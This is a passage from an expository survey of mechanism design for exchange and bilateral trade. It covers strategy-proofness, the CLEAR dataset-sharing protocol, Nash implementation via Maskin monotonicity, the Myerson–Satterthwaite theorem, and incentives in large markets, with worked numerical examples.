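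*Mechanisms for Trading Durable Goods* (Oren and Roth, 2021) obtains more trade by simplifying preferences further. In its model, people will give up anything they own for anything they want, and care only about how many wanted items they receive. A DSIC algorithm can then maximize the number of items that reach someone who wants them, whereas a mechanism that uses a fixed order can be efficient but produce far fewer trades. This result assumes that each item changes hands at most once. If people can use an item and then trade it for another, as with books, and nobody wants more than k items, no DSIC algorithm can guarantee much more than 2/k of the maximum.

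### When only the best good matters

In *Two Case Studies for Trading Multiple Indivisible Goods with Indifferences* (Sonoda, Fujita and colleagues, 2014), traders have top-only preferences. They judge a bundle by its best good, and if the best goods are the same, they prefer the bundle with more goods. For example, someone with tickets to three films showing at the same time can watch only the best one, but can get a fixed refund for each of the others.

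The mechanism splits each person into separate traders, one for each good they own. A person's traders all point to that person's favourite remaining good until one of them receives something, and then to every remaining good. A version of top trading cycles that handles ties carries out the trades. Everyone ends up with as many goods as they started with, so a lie could help someone only by getting them a better top good. As in the housing market, nobody can use a false report to get a good that was traded before their turn. Sonoda and colleagues prove that the mechanism is DSIC, individually rational and Pareto efficient.

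Top-only preferences remove the conflict in the original example of Ana and Ben. Ana wants the guitar and doesn't care whether she also has the bicycle or the tent once she has it, so the mechanism can give Ben the bicycle. Ben would like the tent as well, but he can't report that he would trade his guitar only for both. Under top-only preferences, if he prefers the pair to his guitar, he must also prefer the better of the two on its own.

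Sonoda and colleagues also found a domain with ties on which no mechanism has all three properties. Each trader sorts goods into three or more classes and compares bundles by the number of goods from the best class, then the second best, and so on. The proof needs only two traders and four goods. They left the case of two classes open. Manjunath and Westkamp's 2025 theorem, as stated, rules out a mechanism for two classes, but its proof needs a third class because it relies on goods that some traders would refuse.

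### Existence is a separate question

Stable allocations always exist in these markets, but the core can be empty when traders own several goods. Echenique and colleagues give conditions under which the weak core is nonempty. One is that traders find each good either acceptable or not and value a bundle by the number of acceptable goods in it. Another applies when goods come in categories, such as houses, cars and boats, and traders can use at most one good from each. They then value a bundle by the number of categories in which it has an acceptable good. The weak core can be empty if traders value the goods in a category at more than two levels, as in an example by Konishi, Quint and Wako with four traders and two categories.

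A third condition applies when no trader is indifferent between two bundles. Whenever two coalitions can each achieve certain payoffs by trading among themselves, their union must be able to give each member at least the payoff from their original coalition, or the lower of the two payoffs for anyone who belonged to both.

None of these conditions guarantees that a DSIC mechanism can find the core allocations. With only two traders, the third condition always holds, because merging two coalitions never produces a group larger than the pair. Ana and Ben in the original example therefore meet it, but no DSIC mechanism can choose between their two core allocations. The same problem arises in larger markets with lexicographic preferences, where a simple algorithm always finds a core allocation but some people can gain by lying.

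*Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves open whether people would report their preferences honestly. It studies markets in which each person ends up with a lottery over single goods. The strict core can be empty in these markets, partly because people who are sure of getting their favourite good are willing to give away anything left over. The paper constructs an equilibrium that always exists, using prices in several currencies, each infinitely more valuable than the next. The resulting allocation is in the weak core and is Pareto efficient.

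Conversely, a DSIC mechanism can work even when the strict core is empty. Suppose Ana likes Ben's and Cara's houses equally and prefers both to her own, while Ben and Cara each rank Ana's house first and their own second. If Ana swaps with Ben, she and Cara can weakly block the result by swapping with each other instead, which helps Cara and leaves Ana no worse off. If Ana swaps with Cara, she and Ben can do the same. The strict core is therefore empty, yet the mechanisms for housing markets with ties still choose one of these swaps, and nobody can gain by lying.

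## Can stable exchange be a Nash equilibrium instead?

A designer can also weaken the incentive requirement instead of narrowing the range of preferences. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their strategy while everyone else keeps theirs. Yang and Kandasamy call a protocol Nash incentive compatible (NIC) if accepting every proposal is best for each trader when all the others accept too. Ben then has to expect the other laboratories to accept, and he may regret accepting if they don't.

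Under this weaker requirement, the profitable refusals in the four-laboratory example no longer matter. Ben gained by refusing Ana only because Ana was going to refuse Dan, and Cara gained by refusing Dan only because Ana was going to refuse everyone. Yang and Kandasamy designed a protocol called CLEAR (Competitive-order Lazy ExchAnges with Retrospection) that is NIC, individually rational and stable for any holdings and any competition levels between 0 and 1.

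### How CLEAR plans a round

In each round, CLEAR builds a list of proposals as if the traders were going to accept all of them:

1. It takes the pairs of traders in increasing order of competition. For each pair, it lists the goods that each could give the other, leaving out anything the recipient already has or is due to receive this round.
2. While both traders have something to offer, it plans another exchange between them and provisionally assigns the two goods. It skips exchanges that someone has already refused.
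3. When one of the two has nothing left to offer, a routine called RetroTrace checks whether changing the exchanges already planned for this round would make room for one more between this pair. If not, CLEAR moves on to the next pair.
4. After the last pair, the planner proposes the whole list at once. If the traders accept everything, the protocol ends. Otherwise it records the refusals and plans another round.

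With the four laboratories, CLEAR first plans an exchange between Ana and Ben, who compete least. It skips the pair of Ben and Cara because Ben is already due to receive dataset 1, then plans an exchange between Cara and Dan. If all four accept, everyone has both datasets after one round.

Suppose Cara refuses Dan and hopes to trade with Ben, who competes with her less. Ben already has dataset 1 from Ana and doesn't need Cara's copy, so Cara ends up without dataset 2. Her utility is −0.2, compared with 0.5 if she had accepted.

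### A rare dataset and a common one

Taking the pairs in this order removes one reason to refuse, but traders may also refuse a common good to try to get a rarer one. Suppose Ana holds datasets 1 and 3, Ben holds dataset 2, and Cara holds dataset 1. The competition levels are 0.1 between Ana and Ben, 0.2 between Ben and Cara, and 0.25 between Ana and Cara.

CLEAR starts with Ana and Ben. Ana could give Ben either of her datasets, and CLEAR picks the lower-numbered one, so the planned swap is dataset 1 for dataset 2. Ana would then have everything. If the planner proposed only this exchange and both accepted, the result would be stable, since Cara has nothing that Ben would still need.

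But Ben would do better to refuse. A stable protocol would then have to offer him the remaining exchanges, and he could get dataset 3 from Ana and dataset 1 from Cara. He would end up with three datasets and a utility of 3 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 2.3, instead of two datasets and a utility of 2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5.

RetroTrace finds the better arrangement before the planner proposes anything:

1. When CLEAR reaches Ben and Cara, Cara has nothing to offer, because Ben is due to receive dataset 1 from Ana.
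2. RetroTrace checks whether Ana could give Ben something else in that exchange, and finds dataset 3.
3. It changes the planned exchange to dataset 3 for dataset 2. Ben now needs dataset 1 again, so CLEAR can plan an exchange between him and Cara.

Ben accepts because he then receives both datasets. Ana accepts too, because only Ben can give her dataset 2, and if she refuses this exchange, he will have nothing else to ask of her.

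With more traders, someone else may already be due to supply the replacement good. RetroTrace then tries to change that exchange in the same way, and continues until it finds a free good or runs out of traders to check. It can change which goods a pair exchanges, but never how many exchanges they make. Counting a good's owners wouldn't be an adequate shortcut, because a good that starts with only two owners may no longer be rare by the time the second one trades, if the first competes little with everyone and has already shared it widely.

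### Why accepting is an equilibrium

Suppose everyone except Ana accepts every proposal. She gains from her own exchanges and loses from those between other traders.

Ana can't reduce the losses by refusing. The others carry out their first-round exchanges whatever she does. If she accepts everything, the protocol then ends, but if she refuses something, later rounds can only add exchanges between other people.

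Ana can't increase her gains either. Yang and Kandasamy prove that, for any level of competition, accepting gives her the largest possible number of exchanges with partners at or below that level. RetroTrace has already searched for a way to add each exchange without giving up an earlier one. To get an extra exchange later, she would therefore have to refuse one with a partner who competes with her no more than the new partner does. So accepting gives her at least as many exchanges as any other strategy. If we list her partners under each strategy from weakest competitor to strongest, each partner she gets by accepting competes with her no more than the partner in the same place on the other list.

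Individual rationality needs a separate proof, because staying out isn't the same as joining and refusing everything. If Ana stays out of the exchange among the four laboratories, CLEAR plans the exchange without her and pairs Ben with Cara. Dan, her strongest competitor, is then left with one dataset. This helps Ana, but she also misses out on a dataset, and her utility is −0.1 instead of 0.5.

In this example, Ana's absence sets off a chain of changes. Ben trades with Cara instead of Ana, so Cara no longer trades with Dan. Ben and Cara still get the same datasets as before, so only the two ends of the chain differ. By joining, Ana gains a good at her end. Yang and Kandasamy show that each chain can end in one of three ways:

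| Who is at the far end, and what happens if Ana joins | Ana's gain from the chain |
|---|---|
| Another trader, who gets one more good | 1 − β |
| Another trader, who gets one good fewer | 1 + β |
| Ana herself, who gets a second good | 2 |

Here β is Ana's competition level with the trader at the far end. Every gain is positive, and outside these chains each pair makes the same number of exchanges with or without her.

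CLEAR is stable because it moves on from a pair of traders only when one of them has nothing new to offer or someone has refused every exchange still possible between them. Later changes to the plan can't alter this, because a trader due to receive a good in a round is still due to receive it, though possibly from someone else.

With n traders and m goods, a round takes at most on the order of n²m² × max(n, m) steps. There are about n² pairs, each pair can make up to m exchanges, and finding each exchange takes at most about m × max(n, m) steps.

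NIC doesn't guarantee that traders will accept exchanges. If everyone else refuses every exchange, Ana's answers make no difference, so everyone refusing every exchange is also a Nash equilibrium. The protocol would still count as stable, because the traders would have refused every remaining exchange.

### Is the result efficient?

Yang and Kandasamy conjecture that when everyone accepts, CLEAR always leaves at least one trader with every good. This is easy to prove for two traders, because they keep swapping until one has nothing new to offer, which means the other has everything. With more traders, RetroTrace seems to be important. In the earlier example, three traders shared nine goods and followed CLEAR without RetroTrace, and each ended up lacking one good. With RetroTrace, one of them gets all nine.

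Tests on nearly five million random cases produced no counterexample to the conjecture. The cases ranged from 10 traders and 10 goods to 100 of each, and each trader started with each good with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The smallest cases had a million trials per setting, but some of the largest had only a hundred, and the tests at probability 0.1 stopped at 60 traders and 60 goods.

Many of these trials were also weak tests of the conjecture. With 10 traders, 10 goods and a 0.9 probability that a trader starts with any given good, each trader has about a 35% chance of starting with all 10. At least one trader does so in roughly 99% of such trials, and the conjecture then holds before anyone trades. The trials at lower probabilities are better evidence, though a counterexample might need a pattern of holdings that random draws seldom produce.

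If the conjecture is true, CLEAR is Pareto efficient whenever each trader's competition levels add up to less than 1. To see why, suppose somebody has every good. That person can't gain any goods in another allocation, so the trader whose holdings change least favourably gains none either. That trader would be no better off if everyone else's holdings changed by the same amount as their own, and is worse off still if any competitor does better than that. So no other allocation is a Pareto improvement.

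When competition is strong for some traders and weak for others, the result can depend on who starts with what. In an example with five traders and three goods, one trader competes at 0.26 with each of the others, who compete with one another at only 0.01. If the strong competitor starts with one good and each of the others with two, CLEAR gives everyone all three. The strong competitor gains 2 − 4 × 0.26 = 0.96, and the others gain 0.45 each. But if the strong competitor also starts with two goods, complete sharing gives that trader only one more good, for a net loss of 0.04. In that case, no stable allocation is a Pareto improvement on the start.

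### Why one round isn't enough

CLEAR finishes in one round if everyone accepts, but it must allow for further rounds. Suppose Ana and Cara each hold dataset 1, Ben holds dataset 2, and the planner has only one round. If the planner proposes both possible exchanges, Ben will refuse one of them, since he needs dataset 1 only once. If the planner proposes only one exchange and somebody refuses it, the protocol ends even though the other exchange, which nobody has refused, would still benefit both parties. So no single-round protocol is both stable and NIC, whatever the competition levels.

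One could require stability only when everyone accepts. The planner could then propose only Ana's exchange with Ben. But if Cara competed with Ben less than Ana did, Ben could refuse Ana and trade privately with Cara.

### A trader who hides a dataset

CLEAR also requires the planner to know what everyone holds. Yang and Kandasamy prove that if the planner had to ask traders what they hold, no stable protocol could make it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to disclose their goods honestly and accept every proposal. They assume traders can hide goods but can't claim goods they don't have, since they might have to hand them over.

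Suppose the traders report the holdings in the last example: dataset 1 for Ana and Cara, and dataset 2 for Ben. The planner should propose only one exchange, since Ben would refuse a second. Suppose the planner proposes the exchange between Ana and Ben, as CLEAR would with the competition levels used above.

Suppose Ana really holds both datasets. If she reports both, the only useful exchange is between Ben and Cara. All three then have both datasets, and Ana's utility is 2 − 2 × (0.1 + 0.25) = 1.3. If she hides dataset 2, the planner sees the same reports as before and proposes that she trade with Ben. She receives a copy of dataset 2, which she already has, but Cara no longer gets it. Ana's utility is then 2 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 1.55.

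If the planner favoured Cara's exchange with Ben instead, Cara would have the same incentive when she was the one with both datasets. Choosing at random wouldn't help either, because Ana would still have some chance of keeping dataset 2 from Cara. The assumption that holdings are public is therefore essential, and it is more plausible for patents than for unpublished data.

### When the planner doesn't know the preferences

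In ordinary exchange economies, the planner doesn't know what people want. If a mechanism asks people for their rankings, requiring honesty to be a Nash equilibrium is no weaker than requiring DSIC. Any ranking Ben might report could be his true one, so if honesty must be best for Ana whenever Ben is honest, it must be best for her against every ranking he could report. In the example with the bicycle, tent and guitar, one trader can gain by lying while the other is honest, whichever trade a stable mechanism selects.

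Theorists therefore stopped requiring traders to report their preferences truthfully and considered only the resulting allocations. A mechanism implements a rule in Nash equilibrium if, for all preferences in the domain, its equilibria lead to exactly the allocations the rule selects, of which there may be several. The traders are assumed to know one another's preferences, but the planner doesn't.

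The word "exactly" excludes mechanisms that also have bad equilibria. Such equilibria are common when traders report only their own rankings. If Ana and Ben both report that they like their own endowments best, an individually rational mechanism must let them keep those endowments, and neither can bring about a trade by changing only their own report.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out that even a strategy-proof rule may have dishonest equilibria with the wrong outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara own houses A, B and C. Takamiya considers these rankings:

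| Trader | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | B, A, C |
| Ben | C, A, B |
| Cara | A, C, B |

If all three are honest, top trading cycles gives everyone their first choice. But suppose Ben reports that he wants A most, and Cara reports that she wants to keep C. Ana and Ben then swap, and Cara keeps her house. Ben can't get C while Cara claims it, and Cara can't get A while Ana and Ben point to each other, so nobody can gain by changing their report alone. (In Takamiya's version Ana lies too, by putting C first, but Cara could then get A by being honest, so those reports don't form an equilibrium.)

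Ben and Cara could both gain by becoming honest together. Takamiya considers equilibria that no group can upset in this way, meaning that no group can change its reports so that some members gain and none lose. Takamiya proves that if traders have strict preferences over their own bundles and the mechanism is individually rational and Pareto efficient, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the allocations in the strict core. So even under a mechanism that rewards lying, Ana and Ben would end up with the tent trade or the bicycle trade if they could coordinate their reports in this way. When the strict core is empty, no such equilibrium exists.

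### Maskin's condition

Eric Maskin found the main condition for implementing a rule in Nash equilibrium. Suppose the rule selects allocation x under one set of preferences but not under another. Then at least one trader must strictly prefer some allocation y to x under the second set but not under the first. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this trader the whistle-blower and y the test allocation.

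To see why the condition is necessary, suppose an equilibrium leads to x under the first set of preferences. Then no trader could have got something they preferred to x by changing only their own message. If there is no whistle-blower, this is still true under the second set, so the same messages are still an equilibrium. The mechanism would then lead to x even though the rule forbids it under the second set.

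Under this condition, called Maskin monotonicity, a stable rule must select both Ana's and Ben's favourite trades in the original example. Suppose first that Ben really does like the tent less than his guitar. The bicycle trade is then the only stable allocation, so the rule must select it. Now restore his original ranking, with the tent above the guitar but below the bicycle. Nothing has overtaken the bicycle trade in either trader's ranking, so monotonicity requires the rule to keep selecting it. The same argument, starting from a ranking in which Ana would refuse the bicycle trade, shows that the rule must also select the tent trade.

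A stable rule can therefore satisfy the condition only by selecting both. Kara and Sonmez (1996), in *Nash implementation of matching rules*, proved more generally that in two-sided matching, any rule that is efficient, individually rational and implementable in Nash equilibrium must select every stable matching. The rule that selects exactly the stable matchings is implementable, so it is the smallest such rule.

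Sonmez states the result in terms of the core, which makes it easy to compare with the theorem about strategy-proofness. A strategy-proof rule has to pick one allocation, so none can exist when traders disagree about which core allocation to choose, whereas a Nash-implementable rule can allow every allocation in the core. The housing market has only one core allocation, and *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) notes that the core there is both strategy-proof and Maskin monotonic.

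The condition isn't quite sufficient. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, note that a rule is implementable if it also meets a second condition, about vetoes. With at least three traders, the rule must select any allocation that all of them, or all but one, like best. If everyone always wants more goods, this second condition never applies, because no two traders have the same favourite allocation. So with at least three such traders and strict preferences, some mechanism has Nash equilibria that lead to exactly the stable allocations. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* credits Vladimir Danilov with a condition that is necessary and sufficient for three or more participants.

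The problem is harder with only two people. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites general impossibility theorems by Maskin and by Hurwicz and David Schmeidler for two-person rules that always select a single Pareto efficient outcome. When three traders describe the same situation, the planner can identify one who disagrees with the other two, but when only two traders disagree, the planner can't tell which of them is lying.

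### What the traders have to know

A standard version of Maskin's mechanism asks each trader to report everyone's preferences, an allocation and a whole number:

1. If all the reports agree and the rule would select the reported allocation, the traders get it.
2. If exactly one trader disagrees, that trader can have a different allocation, but only one that they would like no better according to what everybody else reported about them.
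3. In all other cases, the trader who names the highest number gets whatever they ask for.

If all traders agree on a false description under which the rule would select the wrong allocation, some trader can gain by asking for the test allocation, so the agreement isn't a Nash equilibrium. Larger disagreements can't be equilibria either, because each trader would want to name a higher number than the others and take everything.

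Postlewaite and Schmeidler doubt that people would play such an equilibrium. Each trader has to know everyone's preferences precisely, and the messages get longer as the number of traders grows. A tiny mistake can also change the outcome abruptly. If Ana reports correctly but Ben and Cara make different errors, the third rule applies and Ana may lose everything she owns, even though the mechanism's equilibria are individually rational.

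They compare this with their own 1978 mechanism, in which traders state how much of each good they want to sell and how much they will spend on each good they want to buy. Small errors have small effects, each trader needs to predict only the others' totals, and any trader can guarantee that they keep their endowment. However, the equilibria aren't fully efficient. One is close to the competitive market outcome when there are many traders, but others involve no trade.

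If traders instead submit complete demand schedules, those who report honestly are guaranteed something at least as good as their endowment and usually better. But the equilibria can be far from the market outcome. In 2018, Postlewaite and Schmeidler knew of no mechanism that implements the market outcome and also protects a trader from loss when they play an equilibrium strategy and others do not.

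Another way to resolve the conflict is to keep dominant strategies and give the planner some information. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) asks how much information the planner would need. The paper studies group decisions with money, where the group can also leave things as they are.

We apply the mechanism to the buyer with v = 10 and the seller with c = 4. A mediator first announces a number r. The good is sold if v − c is at least r/2, and then the buyer pays c + r/2 and the seller receives v − r/2. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy for any r, because neither trader's report affects their own price.

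| r | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Sale with a deficit of 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | Sale with a balanced budget |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | Sale with 2 left over |
| 14 | – | – | No sale |

The mechanism is efficient and needs no subsidy if the gain from trade is between r/2 and r, so the mediator only has to know the gain to within a factor of two. With n people, the range is from (n − 1)r/n to r, which narrows as n grows. If the budget must balance exactly, r must equal the gain.

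Nakamura proves that, when people may place any value on the alternatives, none of these requirements can be relaxed by widening the range for any r. The proof for balanced budgets assumes at least two alternatives to leaving things as they are, so it doesn't cover the case where only one sale is possible. In that case, a mediator who knew a price between c and v could post it. A mediator who is unsure of the gain can avoid a deficit by announcing a larger r, but this leaves less money for the traders and may prevent the sale.

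## Do beliefs about other traders, or large numbers of them, remove the conflict?

Traders often have a fair idea of what the others want, but rarely the exact knowledge that Nash implementation assumes. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honesty gives each trader the highest expected gain when the others are honest. Traders calculate this gain from beliefs, which the designer shares, about how likely each possible value is. Lying can then do better than honesty against some reports, as long as honesty is best on average.

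Sometimes this is enough to remove the conflict. In an earlier example, the seller's value c was 2 or 8 and the buyer's value v was 6 or 10, and every efficient DSIC mechanism ran a deficit. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the mechanism sets these prices:

| | c = 2 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| v = 6 | 6 | No sale |
| v = 10 | 7 | 8 |

Every worthwhile sale happens, nobody loses and the budget balances. A buyer with v = 10 who knew that c was 2 would report 6 and save 1. But if c is 8, the buyer would miss a purchase with a gain of 2 by reporting 6, so honesty is better on average. A seller with c = 2 could gain 1 by reporting 8 to a buyer with v = 10, but would miss a sale with a gain of 4 if v is 6. The other two lies lead only to sales at a loss.

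The mechanism depends on the shared beliefs. If the buyer thought c = 2 was more than twice as likely as c = 8, the buyer would gain by lying.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that averaging doesn't help enough when values vary continuously. They assume that traders are risk-neutral, that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Under these conditions, no mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, individually rational and efficient without a subsidy. Individual rationality here requires only that traders who know their own value don't *expect* to lose. The revelation principle also holds for this kind of equilibrium, so the theorem covers every bargaining procedure.

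The main steps of the proof are easiest to follow when both values are uniform between 0 and 1:

1. Let q(v) be the probability that an honest buyer with value v gets the good. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount h could report v, pay the same on average and gain an extra h × q(v). Honesty must be at least as good as that. Applying the same argument to the lower-value buyer shows that the difference can't exceed h × q(v + h). So the buyer's expected gain rises with v at the rate q(v).
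2. Under efficient trade, a sale happens whenever c is below v, so q(v) = v. A buyer with value v therefore gains v²/2 more than a buyer with value 0. The average of v²/2 is 1/6.
3. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected gain rises as c falls, at a rate equal to the probability of a sale. Sellers on average gain 1/6 more than a seller with c = 1.
4. The two traders would therefore need 1/3 on average, plus whatever the buyer with v = 0 and the seller with c = 1 receive. Trade creates only 1/6. So the expected gains of those two must add up to −1/6, and at least one of them would do better to stay away.

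The proof uses only honesty on average, which is why the smallest subsidy is the same 1/6 that VCG costs. For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy is

∫ P(c < t) × P(v > t) dt,

where t runs from the lowest possible buyer value to the highest possible seller value. The subsidy is small when the ranges barely overlap. If c is uniform between 0 and 1 and v is uniform between 0.9 and 1.9, it is about 0.09, a tenth of the expected gain from trade.

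Requiring honesty to be best only on average does help if traders can't refuse to take part. Under DSIC, efficiency and a balanced budget conflict even without individual rationality. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with showing that Bayesian incentive compatibility removes this conflict. In the uniform case, the buyer could pay the seller 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not there is a sale. Honesty is then best on average, trade is efficient and the budget balances. But the buyer's expected gain is v²/2 − 1/12, so a buyer with v below about 0.41 expects to lose.

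### How much does averaging gain?

If some worthwhile sales must be given up, the least valuable ones should go first, and the proof shows how many. Allowing a buyer with value v to trade also raises the expected gains of the fraction 1 − v of buyers with higher values. Allowing a seller with value c to trade also raises the expected gains of the fraction c of sellers with lower values. The gains from the sales must cover both increases, so v − c ≥ 1 − v + c must hold on average, which means the average gain per sale must be at least 1/2.

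Efficient trade has an average gain per sale of only 1/3. If the good is sold only when v − c is at least d, the average rises to (1 + 2d)/3, which reaches 1/2 when d = 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that this is the best possible mechanism for uniform values. Since a gain of x has probability density 1 − x, the expected gain is

∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

This is 84% of the 1/6 available, while the best posted price, 1/2, achieves 1/8, or 75%. The mechanism misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those sales account for only 16% of the available gain.

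A simple form of haggling can achieve this. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which the buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between. This midpoint rule also rewarded lying in the first buyer-seller example. If both values are uniform between 0 and 12, in one equilibrium the seller asks for 2c/3 + 3 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1. Both traders exaggerate, and they trade exactly when v − c is at least 3, a quarter of the range. When v = 10 and c = 4, the seller asks for 5.67, the buyer offers 7.67 and they trade at 6.67. When v = 6 and c = 4, the seller asks for 5.67 but the buyer offers only 5, so they miss a sale worth 2.

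However, the game has other equilibria. If the seller always asks for 12 and the buyer always offers 0, neither can gain by changing their own price, and they never trade.

A profit-maximizing broker who controls the trade would restrict it further. For values between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that the broker would offer the seller v − 1/2 and charge the buyer c + 1/2, so a sale happens only when v − c is at least 1/2. These terms produce half of the available gain, and the broker keeps half of that.

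The 84% figure also assumes that traders predict each other's behaviour correctly. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, instead assumes that they reason through a limited number of steps. A level-1 trader responds to a naive guess about what the other will do, a level-2 trader assumes the other is level-1, and so on. If the designer can observe the traders' levels, Myerson and Satterthwaite's description of the best mechanisms largely holds. If not, only randomly drawn posted prices give traders of every level a reason to be honest.

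### When does efficient trade return?

The theorem does not apply to the example with prices of 6, 7 and 8 because each trader has only two possible values. It also does not apply to Myerson and Satterthwaite's example with a posted price of 2, where only the endpoints of the ranges occurred. They point out that spreading even a small probability over all of both ranges makes full efficiency impossible again. The efficiency loss can be tiny, though, because the posted price would fail only in the rare cases when a value falls between the endpoints.

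*Efficient Bilateral Trade* reports that with several buyers, trade can be fully efficient for a range of distributions in which buyers and sellers differ. It also shows that one buyer and one seller can sometimes trade efficiently if they dislike risk or if the value of a dollar to them depends on how much money they have.

Ownership matters too. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two people who can trade two assets for money. Each privately knows what each asset would be worth to them alone and what both would be worth together. The table shows whether any distributions of values allow a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible, efficient and individually rational with a balanced budget:

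| Assets | One person owns both | Each owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Different, worth more together | Never | For some distributions |
| Different, worth less together | For some distributions | Never |
| Identical, worth more together | Never | For some distributions |
| Identical, worth less together | Never | For some distributions |

Suppose Ana and Ben each own one of two patents. Either patent alone is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them, and the pair is worth between 3 and 4. Whoever values the pair more should have both. A mechanism can give both patents to the person who reports the higher value for the pair, charge that person the other's report minus 1, and pay the other person 1. If the reports are 3.8 and 3.4, the winner pays 2.4 and the loser receives 1. Honesty is a dominant strategy, as in a second-price auction, and neither trader is worse off. The mechanism always collects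 at least 1 more than it pays out. If honesty only has to be best on average, the designer can return all of this surplus to the traders.

If Ana owned both patents at the start, Ben would be a buyer for a package that each values at between 3 and 4, and the original theorem would apply. Ana could refuse to trade and keep a package worth up to 4. When each owns one patent, an owner who refuses keeps a patent worth at most 1, so it costs much less to persuade them to take part.

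The positive result for different assets that are worth less together applies more narrowly. Figueroa and Skreta note that it holds only if owning both assets is sometimes worse than owning just one. This could happen with patents that carry maintenance fees, but not if the owner can discard an unwanted asset for free.

### Does a large market make honesty safe?

Ana could gain by lying about her rice because her report affected the rate at which she traded it for beans. In a large market, one person's effect on the price is usually small. *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies* (Postlewaite and Roberts, 1976) studies a mechanism in which consumers announce how much they want to buy and sell at each price, and trade at a price that clears the market. It proves that the gain from lying goes to zero if the market grows by adding copies of the same consumers, or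 if it approaches a limit in which small changes in the economy cause only small changes in the market-clearing prices.

We can calculate the gain in the earlier rice and beans economy, where Ana started with 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans and Ben with the reverse. Suppose there are n people like Ana and n like Ben, and everyone but Ana is honest:

| n | Ana's utility if honest | Ana's highest utility from lying |
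|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.377 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.068 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.0025 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.000025 |

The gain from lying soon falls about a hundredfold each time the market grows tenfold. It never reaches zero, so the mechanism isn't DSIC at any size, but if working out the best lie took even a little effort, traders would do better to be honest.

*Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* credits later papers by Hammond, by Champsaur and Laroque, and by Jackson with proving that the market mechanism becomes strategy-proof in the limit as the number of traders grows. Mechanisms that are exactly DSIC don't necessarily become more efficient with more traders. A posted price, for instance, stays inefficient however many traders there are, unless it happens to clear the market.

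Having many traders doesn't always remove the conflict when goods are indivisible. Suppose a hundred buyers each value one unit at 10, a hundred sellers each value theirs at 2, and the mechanism picks the midpoint of the market-clearing prices, which is 6. If one buyer reports 2.01 instead, all hundred units sell only at prices between 2 and 2.01. The price drops to 2.005, and that buyer still gets a unit. The same lie would work with a million traders on each side. But the example depends on there being exactly as many buyers as sellers. With one extra seller, the price would be 2 even if every buyer told the truth.

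Such coincidences are unlikely when values vary independently. Suppose there are m buyers and m sellers of single units, with values uniform between 0 and 1. The VCG deficit is again the number of units sold times the gap between the highest and lowest market-clearing prices. On average, m/2 units are sold and the gap is 1/(2m + 1), so the expected deficit is m/(4m + 2). The expected gain from trade is m²/(4m + 2), so the deficit is 1/m of the gain. It equals the whole gain with one trader on each side, a tenth of it with ten and a hundredth with a hundred. By the argument about expected gains, no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism can achieve full efficiency with a smaller expected subsidy, so full efficiency without a subsidy remains impossible for every m.

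Gresik and Satterthwaite (1985), in *The Rate At Which a Simple Market Becomes Efficient*, studied how quickly the losses shrink without a subsidy under the best possible mechanisms. Later papers studied the same question for double auctions, in which buyers and sellers submit prices and the auction sets a price that clears the market. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams proved in 1994 that traders' exaggeration in a double auction shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and that the share of the gain lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/m².

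The second rate follows roughly from the first. When traders exaggerate by about 1/m, the only sales lost are worth about 1/m each, and the number of such sales stays roughly constant. The total loss is therefore about 1/m, while the total gain from trade grows in proportion to m.

These rates describe how quickly losses fall as a market grows, not how large they are in a particular small market. The results assume that each trader wants or owns only one unit and that traders know how values are distributed.

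Azevedo and Budish (2011), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a standard that relies less on shared beliefs. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for anyone who treats prices, or their equivalent, as unaffected by their own report. The standard is weaker than DSIC because it considers incentives only in the limit of a large market and assumes that traders know only how likely different reports are, not the reports themselves. The buyer who cut the price from 6 to 2.005 needed to know more than that, because the manipulation depended on everyone's exact values.

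Azevedo and Budish place their standard, strategy-proofness in the large, between two older ones. Approximate strategy-proofness limits the gain from lying against every set of reports, while approximate Bayesian incentive compatibility limits the average gain for one commonly known distribution. Strategy-proofness in the large is based on the average gain for many possible distributions. Mechanisms that reward lying even in huge markets, such as those in which winners pay their own bids, fail this standard, but it doesn't by itself establish how large a market must be before honesty is safe.

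Large numbers help less when everyone on each side must share one outcome. Xu, Zhang and Conitzer (2023), in *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups*, give the example of one football club buying the use of a pitch from another. All the buying club's members pay the same amount, and all the selling club's members receive the same amount. If the mechanism is deterministic and the budget must balance exactly, every DSIC mechanism fixes a price in advance and has the members vote on it. When buyers value the pitch more on average, such a mechanism becomes efficient as the clubs grow, because trade is then almost always the efficient outcome. When sellers value it at least as much on average, no DSIC mechanism is guaranteed to approach full efficiency, but the available gain per member goes to zero, so the loss per member is small. Individual rationality applies only to each club as a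 whole, so some members may be worse off.

### Standards that need no shared beliefs

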